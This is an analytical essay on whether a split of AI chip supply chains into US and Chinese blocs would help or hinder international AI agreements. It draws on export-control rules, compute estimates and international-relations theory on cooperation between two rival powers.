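# Would two separate compute blocs make international AI agreements easier?

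## The question and the background it needs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips (accelerators), which are processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series, and run by the thousand in data centres. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a gradual split of the chip supply chain into two competing ecosystems, one under the United States and its allies and the other under China, as each power tries to depend less on its rival. If the split goes far enough, it will produce two compute blocs, each with its own chip designers, factories, data centres and AI developers, and each answering mainly to one government. Separation is the degree to which the two blocs have stopped using the same suppliers, and it varies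 by stage of chipmaking.

The split matters to diplomacy because most proposals for international limits on dangerous AI work through hardware, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight of them. If the United States and China each develop their own chip supply, they might find it easier to reach an agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. But each might also be unable to see what the other is doing, or to do much about it.

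### Why agreements reach for chips

Developing an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard argument for focusing rules on compute. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy and share it at almost no cost, even after the original host deletes it. Nobody can copy a chip this way, and a chip running one user's calculation is unavailable to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on four properties: outsiders can detect it, its holder can exclude others from using it, it is measurable, and few firms make it. They don't rate data, algorithms or talent high on any of these.

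Training a leading model can be detected because it takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, with a large power supply and heavy cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was probably above 100 megawatts. Exclusion is even simpler, because whoever holds a chip decides who may send it instructions and can unplug it as a last resort.

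The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the FLOP it performs per second, so the number of chips limits how large a run they can finish in a given time. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, together perform 10¹⁸ a second at full use. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. A hundred such chips would need nearly four months. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed throughout.

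An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre does not know what they are being used for, because the same data centre can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an existing one. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore distinguish between checking where a chip is and checking who uses it and for what purpose.

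Some analysts also doubt that the counting used in nuclear arms control would work for AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison (2023) observed that nuclear weapons could be counted because they were physical objects, whereas the decisive advances in AI happen in people's heads and in laboratories. They nonetheless favoured talks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, goes further. It regards AI as a general-purpose technology and the contest over it as an industrial competition for chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control was not designed to handle.

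Compute is a partial answer to Kissinger and Allison, because it is the one input to AI that is shipped as physical goods. It is a weaker answer to the institute, because the same chips serve the ordinary economy, and a state that limits them for safety may also fall behind industrially. Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. Any fixed limit therefore becomes looser over time unless the parties revise it.

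### The supply chain, in order

The first step in making a chip is designing its circuits, and most firms that do this own no chip factories. The leading designers are American. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Nvidia first, then AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent by value of two scarce inputs in 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei is the main Chinese designer, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power.

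The next step is fabrication, in which a factory, or fab, prints the design onto silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Samsung of South Korea is another large manufacturer, and some plants in the United States have begun production with public subsidies. The Chinese counterpart is SMIC. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats Huawei and SMIC as a team competing against Nvidia and TSMC. It urges the U.S. government to stop the Chinese pair from offering a viable alternative.

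A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, is mounted beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three HBM makers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with no rival at comparable scale.

Every fab in turn relies on specialised machines. The most critical use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. EUV technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Other toolmakers, such as Applied Materials in the United States, supply the other machines.

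A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. The US government uses chokepoints by imposing export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or services abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules, and since October 2022 they have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

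The finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A developer can also use chips through remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad so that only instructions and results cross the border. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around American chip controls in this way. Export controls can achieve their purpose only if someone can stop such renting, spot chips that reach a forbidden buyer through third countries, and confirm who uses a chip after its sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls supply none of these abilities. When a Chinese company rents American chips, the owner can cut off its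 access, but that is no longer true once the company runs its models on Huawei chips at home.

### What an agreement might contain

The least demanding proposal is an incident hotline that officials on both sides can use when an AI system does something dangerous. It is modeled on the Cold War nuclear hotline, which *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) cites as one precedent for a US–China deal on AI. A hotline needs no inspectors, but a duty to report every serious incident would need them, because a government can hide an incident.

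Official talks and declarations of principle need no inspectors either. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists a dialogue on military uses of AI among its options. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a statement that rests on each leader's word. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, describes it in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security.

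How much checking an agreement on common safety tests needs depends on what the parties share. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) distinguishes an agreement on how to test models, with each side keeping its results to itself, from an agreement to share the results as well. The first doesn't require either side to admit outsiders. The second would probably require inspections, or a feed of data-centre activity to an outside body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. Sharing results also has a drawback even if neither side cheats. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in the same article that a model's safety data is hard to tell apart from data that would help a rival build one.

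A cap on training runs is among the most demanding agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model. Such a cap is worthless without checks because a state that trains in secret while its rival complies gains an advantage over that rival, and governments care about relative gains as well as absolute ones. The worst case is breakout, in which one side leaves or breaks the agreement and builds the forbidden system before the other can respond. As a rough test, a promise needs checking when a party could break it undetected and benefit from doing so.

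### Four steps to a binding deal

An agreement as demanding as a training cap can fail at four points. First, the governments have to agree to it, which requires each to prefer the terms to no deal and to think that the other is not using the talks to gain time.

Each government then has to make its own companies comply with an agreement and take responsibility for the partner countries that host its bloc's chips. The United States and the Soviet Union owned the warheads they promised to limit, but private companies lead the development of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the leading laboratories as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right.

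Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. A state can do some of this alone, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. Other methods need the other party's cooperation, such as inspecting data centres or checking production records from chip factories. A training cap probably needs both, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show which calculations are running inside.

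The last element is enforcement, which means making a violation do the violator more harm than good. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, as a last resort, disrupting a forbidden AI project. Of these, export controls depend most directly on a shared supply chain, because a state can withhold only what the other side still needs to buy.

These steps need different kinds of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, think that tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres is technically feasible today, but they deliberately leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis. Their result is relevant to verification but provides little evidence about whether either government would sign.

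### Two views of separate blocs

No single author makes the whole case that two blocs would make agreement easier, so it has to be pieced together from several sources. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers and saw in that a "narrow window of opportunity" to restrain the most dangerous uses. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition under the same two governments, partly because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must consent to a change. The Economist thinks a bilateral route is more likely than a global one, since the two countries house 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. Brundage and Werner add that Washington cannot keep China from more compute indefinitely and that a deal could rest on shared interests without shared values. The Economist also reports Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that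 Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. If he is right, a China that makes its own chips might bargain with less fear of being locked into second place. The step from two powers to two separate supply systems is an inference that none of these writers draws. Kissinger and Allison described a duopoly at a time when China, as they noted, still lagged in making advanced semiconductors. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees significant technological and economic uncertainty about whether the duopoly will last.

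The opposing view is that separation would remove the means of checking compliance and punishing violations. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed, because so few plants exist. If China had a complete supply chain of its own, outsiders would need Beijing's consent at every stage. Scher and colleagues, whose coalition supports the first view, also warn that looser supply-chain bottlenecks could help rule out robust monitoring, which they treat as a reason to act soon. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling as one way that controls on compute can defeat themselves, by giving the targeted countries a reason to build their own supply. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that American controls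 on China have already blocked progress towards a common safety regime. He also fears that closer ties between secretive developers and their governments will leave each country guessing at the other's progress, until one considers attacking the other's data centres. His objection to holding China back would lose force if China no longer needed American chips, but his concern about secrecy would still apply.

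## How separate the two compute systems are

Both views assume that two blocs exist. In early December 2026, this was true of only some stages of the supply chain. Chinese and American companies ran their own data centres at home, but they still depended on many of the same chip designers, factories and toolmakers.

| Stage | Shared suppliers? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Partly | Dutch and Japanese firms sell to both sides, with limits on what China may buy |
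| High-bandwidth memory | Partly | Korean and American firms dominate; US licence rules restrict sales to China |
| Fabrication | Partly, and less since November | TSMC serves American designers and steers Chinese ones towards older processes; SMIC serves China |
| AI chips | Partly, and less each year | Chinese data centres buy from both Nvidia and Huawei |
| Training software | Partly | Most large Chinese developers use Nvidia's; DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips |
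| Data centres at home | No | Each side's companies run their own |
| Data centres abroad | Yes, but now subject to US licences | Chinese companies rent American chips, mostly in South-East Asia |

### What each side holds

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as Epoch AI does. The result leaves out memory and networking, so it overstates the performance of chips that are hard to run in large groups.

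Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. Google alone holds about 5 million, a quarter of Epoch AI's world estimate.

China's total compute is harder to establish because smugglers brought in much of it. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

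Two ChinaTalk writers made higher estimates than Epoch AI. One added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got 2.7 million. The other estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need, and got 2.8 million before seeing the first figure. ChinaTalk concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Renting may explain the gap with Epoch AI. Analysts think Chinese companies rent about a quarter of their compute abroad, and subtracting a quarter from 2.7 million leaves about 2 million.

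China has between 10 and 16 per cent of the world's AI compute, depending on the totals used. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 15 per cent for China and 70 per cent for the United States. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, cites the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which puts American AI data-centre capacity at almost 40 times China's. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the five largest American owners hold about 14 million H100 equivalents, a fortieth of that is 350,000, which is less than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone. A ratio of between five and seven to one fits the evidence better, though it has probably widened during 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which co-designs Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of them in the third quarter, about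 as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

### Nvidia and Huawei in the Chinese market

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence to sell chips as powerful as the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000. The H200 has the same peak speed and more memory.

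To qualify for the relaxation, an exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers or exceed half of what it had shipped of the same product within the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips before export, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use them remotely.

By then Beijing was encouraging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in bulk, according to a Reuters report that Exame cites, though a few smaller shipments had got through. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding some American licences, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Beijing was therefore turning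 away chips that, on the figures above, would add about 30 per cent to the stock of compute China held at the end of 2025. For this one product, the Chinese government was doing more to separate the blocs than the American government was.

According to the market research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, the most of any supplier. That was 34 per cent of the total, but 44 per cent fewer chips than a year earlier. Huawei came second with 572,000, or 28 per cent, up from just over 300,000. Shipments of GPUs, the general-purpose chips that most developers use for training, fell by 26 per cent to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators grew by almost 80 per cent to more than a million. Four Chinese suppliers made 95 per cent of those other accelerators: Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Kunlunxin, which has ties to Baidu.

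These are counts of units, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Other estimates of Nvidia's share differ. For 2025, the brokerage Bernstein gave Nvidia about 40 per cent of the Chinese market, and Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, gives it 55 per cent. Bernstein also predicted that Nvidia would fall to around 8 per cent in 2026, far below what IDC found for the first half, although the two firms may not be measuring the same thing. The fall in Nvidia's share is much clearer than its exact level. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the share at about 95 per cent before the export controls.

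### Where Chinese developers train their best models

Market share is also a poor guide to which chips do the most demanding work, because a company can develop a model on Nvidia's chips and then use Chinese ones to answer its customers' questions. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) found this split in July.

Some of the evidence for Nvidia's hold on training is thin. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* repeats the claim from Nikkei Asia, but the claim rests on DePue's own research. Better evidence is that large Chinese technology companies still train mostly with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system,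 and must adapt their code to move to another maker's chips. DeepSeek is furthest along in that move. It has published tools for running calculations on Huawei's Ascend 950 and plans to use that chip as the main platform for training its V5 model in 2027.

Much of the Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies use is outside China. This began with a gap in the October 2023 rules, in which BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting out their computing power counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of American AI chips, and that data centres there rented capacity to Chinese customers.

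Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this share would be a quarter at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027, with overseas compute growing from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. It made these projections before the November rule, so they now indicate what Chinese companies stood to lose.

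The agreement between the two estimates may be misleading, because cloud companies do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries to set bounds instead, by estimating how much American cloud capacity would remain after American labs took their share. Its range is 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to American AI technology on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The United States and Singapore were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing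 power to Chinese customers, over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had also already passed the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Anyone who exports or passes on advanced American AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a Chinese company. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the two dozen countries, including China, under a US arms embargo. According to the National Law Review (2026), data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together towards this threshold.

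The threshold equals 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. At full speed, these would take just over fifteen days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose. A Chinese developer can therefore train a substantial model while staying under the threshold. But it can't rent the many thousands of chips in one place that a leading model needs unless the data centre and its suppliers obtain licences.

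Sellers also have to check who owns the buyer and who its customers are. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Beijing firm cannot avoid the rule by signing through a Singapore subsidiary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not disclose who its customers are, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. A data centre that starts renting above the threshold to a Chinese company years after the sale needs authorisation then, even if its owner had no part in the original purchase.

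Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence whoever the customer is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. It is unclear how far these governments will cooperate. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as needing licences, with an exception for certain approved entities.

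Data centres that were already renting above the threshold to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt, but Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this by giving their operators the same 90 days.

BIS will review each application for remote access on its merits, so none of this amounts to a ban. BIS also claims that renting to Chinese companies was in many cases already illegal under the 2023 wording. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. If BIS is right, data-centre owners could be liable for contracts they thought were lawful.

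### How companies responded

Before any licence decision, at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia, The Straits Times reported, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Even before the rule, Oracle had cancelled a deal worth about $7 billion that would have given Tencent access to about 100,000 advanced chips in the region. Oracle cancelled it under pressure from the Trump administration, according to a Financial Times report cited by Exame.

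On 2 December, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, The Straits Times). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget. It might spend more on Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, but Huawei would remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance planned to spend more on chips it designs itself and on Huawei and Cambricon.

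The report relies on four unnamed sources, and none of the three companies commented. The companies had not settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. The report is evidence that they intended to switch, but the same sources doubted that Chinese factories could make enough chips.

The smaller developers are better evidence of how much Chinese training had depended on chips abroad. Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without overseas compute its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Both companies have a reason to exaggerate, since complaints may help them get licences or support from Beijing. The delays may also reflect a general shortage of chips more than a need for Nvidia's in particular. Whether the companies lacked Nvidia chips or chips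 of any make, Chinese supply could not fill the gap at once.

The larger companies expected to slow down as well. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to grow more slowly. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, thinks the start-ups will suffer most, because they will have to rent from their larger rivals. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he would rather see the curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves".

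### What the two sides still share upstream

A Chinese company that switches from Nvidia to a Chinese chip designer still needs a manufacturer to make the chip. Some designers had used TSMC and Samsung, helped by a provision in the US rules that allowed certain chips without an individual licence. The November rule ended this for designers with a Chinese parent company unless BIS has approved or authorised them. TSMC then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Both blocs still use TSMC, but it now generally steers Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations old.

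That leaves SMIC, which Ho says is running at 98 per cent of capacity. Buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei said in September that it could not make enough AI equipment for the Chinese market, so it was limiting its expansion abroad. Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, for example, rivals a leading Nvidia system on some measures. But this approach uses more of the scarce chips, and each system costs about $8 million.

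Memory is a second constraint. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted now covered high-bandwidth memory. The remote-access control of November 2026 does not cover memory, so the earlier limits still apply. With memory in short supply, Huawei and Cambricon raised their prices. A card with Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September.

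Chinese factories also still buy foreign chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on selling China equipment for advanced chips, which suggests that those sales continue. Allen Chang of Goldman Sachs says that Chinese factories' expansion plans have exceeded analysts' expectations, but that access to this equipment is still one of the bottlenecks.

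### How far "two blocs" is a forecast

Two compute blocs already exist in ownership and government policy. American and Chinese companies own separate stocks of compute, the US government restricts what leaves its bloc, and the Chinese government restricts what enters its own. Most AI chips now shipped to Chinese data centres are Chinese, at least by number.

The Chinese bloc has not yet shown that it can produce leading AI systems on its own. At the end of 2025, smuggled chips probably made up about a third of its compute, and by 2026 its companies were renting perhaps another quarter or more of what they used. Its chip factories also need foreign machines. DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test, because it is meant to train mainly on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, it will show that one laboratory can do without Nvidia, but not that SMIC could supply all the others. If an agreement is signed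 in the next year or two, there will probably be one large system and a much smaller one that still relies on it for some of its inputs.

The two systems are less separate in models than in chips, and for models the United States partly depends on China. Many small and medium-sized American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear an American ban.

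Washington could also reverse course. It issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, said four months later that it would not enforce the system, opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 and restricted remote access that November. The latest rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and a trade deal between the two governments could soften it. Chinese buying habits may be harder to reverse. Huang argues that developers who adopt local chips also adopt the software that comes with them, and a new export licence may not be enough to win them back.

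## Bargaining between two parties instead of many

China's compute system still relies on foreign suppliers, though less each year. Whether its independence would help an agreement depends partly on an old dispute in international relations about why rival governments sometimes keep promises that no higher authority can enforce. Some scholars think two parties manage this more easily than many, while others think two rivals find it hardest because anything one gains puts the other further behind.

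### Why fewer parties should help

The case for two blocs draws on the theory of bipolarity, which compares a world of two great powers with a world of several. Its best-known author, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, starts from anarchy, meaning that states have no government above them and must provide for their own security. With three or more great powers, a state relies on allies as well as on its own strength, so it has to guess what several governments will do, whereas with two, each mostly watches the other. In the theory, both powers also have a reason to manage common dangers, since they have the most at stake and the means to act. But the theory is about the stability of the balance of power, which can be stable without any agreement between the two governments.

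In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) analyzes agreements using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Players who meet only once will both cheat. If players expect to meet again, they can use tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, so a player who cheats is punished in the next round.

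More parties make an agreement harder to negotiate and monitor. Two parties have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and twenty have 190. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington and Moscow avoided a war, with 1914, when far more governments had to work out one another's interests in a hurry. A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, cannot tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to carry out its own policy.

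Retaliation is also harder to target when there are many parties. Oye imagines the prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners instead of two, where a confession by any one of them convicts them all. The other nineteen can punish a confession only by confessing themselves, which hurts everyone. The alliances of 1914 had the same problem, because retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all of them.

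Oye links this to the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that members of a large group are tempted to enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. Small groups have less free-riding because members notice who isn't contributing. Later formal work proved a version of Olson's claim for international agreements, but found that how many countries count as "small" depends on the problem. Two is therefore a safe number of parties, though five may be few enough for some agreements.

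Separate supply chains would usefully reduce the number of parties to an agreement. A limit on chips enforced through the supply chain would now need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as the United States and China. Oye notes that an embargo on a critical technology can fail if a single supplier defects. If each bloc made its own chips, Washington and Beijing could each restrict production at home without depending on the other's suppliers. Washington would still need its partners to cooperate, since most of those suppliers belong to its bloc.

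But separate compute would not change the number of rivals. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers whether or not they buy chips from the same factories, and their talks, including those of 2026, can be bilateral either way. Bipolarity theory therefore supports a two-power agreement in general, but only a small part of it supports separate compute.

Oye adds that a deal among fewer parties usually achieves less and harms those left out, who may then undermine it. When governments made exclusive trade deals in the 1930s, Britain responded by securing preferential access to its empire and working against other countries' agreements. States outside a US–China limit on AI training could similarly undermine it by hosting the forbidden runs. Marina Yue Zhang, in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), describes Indonesia as a swing state that both powers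 are courting, and notes that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar obtained advanced American chips in return for building data centres to American standards. Such countries could use their hardware to ignore a two-party agreement unless one of the two powers took responsibility for their compliance.

### Why rivalry may weigh most between two

The main theoretical objection comes from realists, who think that the lack of a world government makes states wary even of deals that benefit them. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), argued that scholars who expected international institutions to solve this problem had misunderstood it, because they worried mainly about cheating. Realists add that a state may refuse a deal that both sides would honor if its partner would gain more, since the partner could one day use the extra gains against it.

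Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, then modelled when such relative gains matter, and found that they matter a great deal between two states. If one gains three units from a deal and the other gains two, the second has lost ground to its only rival. With several rivals of similar size, a state that refuses a deal may fall behind those that make deals, so refusing is less attractive. On this account, states that care about rank find it hardest to cooperate when there are only two of them.

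Grieco did not accept that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), he objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He preferred a model by Robert Powell, but said that it ignored other reasons why states become sensitive to relative gains. This dispute is mostly about how much the problem shrinks with more states. Snidal's model and Grieco's realism agree about two states, which is the relevant case for a deal between the United States and China.

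The problem may still be smaller if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because relative gains then matter much less in Snidal's model. Oye gives the example of a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, which each prefers to the rabbit he could catch alone, so a hunter deserts only if he fears that the others will. Some AI risks may have this structure. If both governments believe that a runaway system would harm its owner as much as its rival, neither gains from building one in secret, and each mainly needs reassurance that the other won't.

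Bipolarity theorists offer a different reply, based on the Cold War. They argue that the two superpowers could worry less about who gained more, because each could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike and no third state was close to catching them. The second condition roughly holds for AI today, if The Economist is right about how much frontier computing power the United States and China hold. The first holds only in part. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so falling behind in AI need not threaten either one's survival, but a government would lose that reassurance if it came to think that its rival's AI could disable its nuclear forces.

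### An illustration: how soon must cheating come to light?

A worked example lets us compare the benefit of having fewer parties with the harm from rivalry between them. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what either government wants.

Suppose states play a prisoner's dilemma every quarter. A state receives 4 if it cheats while its partner complies, 3 if both comply, 2 if both cheat and 1 if it complies while its partner cheats. To represent rivalry, each state subtracts part of its partner's payoff from its own. The share it subtracts is r′ = r/(n − 1), where r is the strength of its concern for relative gains and n is the number of states. With r = 0.5, a state with one rival subtracts half of that rival's payoff. A state with four rivals spreads its concern among them and subtracts an eighth of each one's payoff.

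Two states with r = 0.5 therefore value mutual compliance at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and mutual cheating at 2 − 1 = 1. Cheating while the other complies is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A state that cheats thus gains 2 per quarter until its partner finds out, then loses 0.5 per quarter once both abandon the deal for good. If neither state cared about relative gains, the cheater would gain 1 per quarter and later lose 1, so rivalry doubles the gain from cheating and halves the later loss.

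Whether the deal survives depends on patience and on the speed of detection. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value today of a unit received next quarter, and let k be the number of quarters before the partner detects cheating. Measured in today's value, a share 1 − d^k of the future comes before detection and a share d^k comes after it. Compliance pays if the later loss, d^k(1 − r′), is at least as large as the earlier gain, (1 − d^k)(1 + 2r′). Rearranging gives the condition

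d^k ≥ (1 + 2r′)/(2 + r′).

The table uses d = 0.97 per quarter, so a government values something a year away at about 89 per cent of its value today.

| Case | Gain per quarter before detection | Loss per quarter afterwards | d^k must be at least | Latest quarter for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for relative gains | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 22 |
| Five rivals, r = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.59 | 17 |
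| Two rivals, r = 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 7 |

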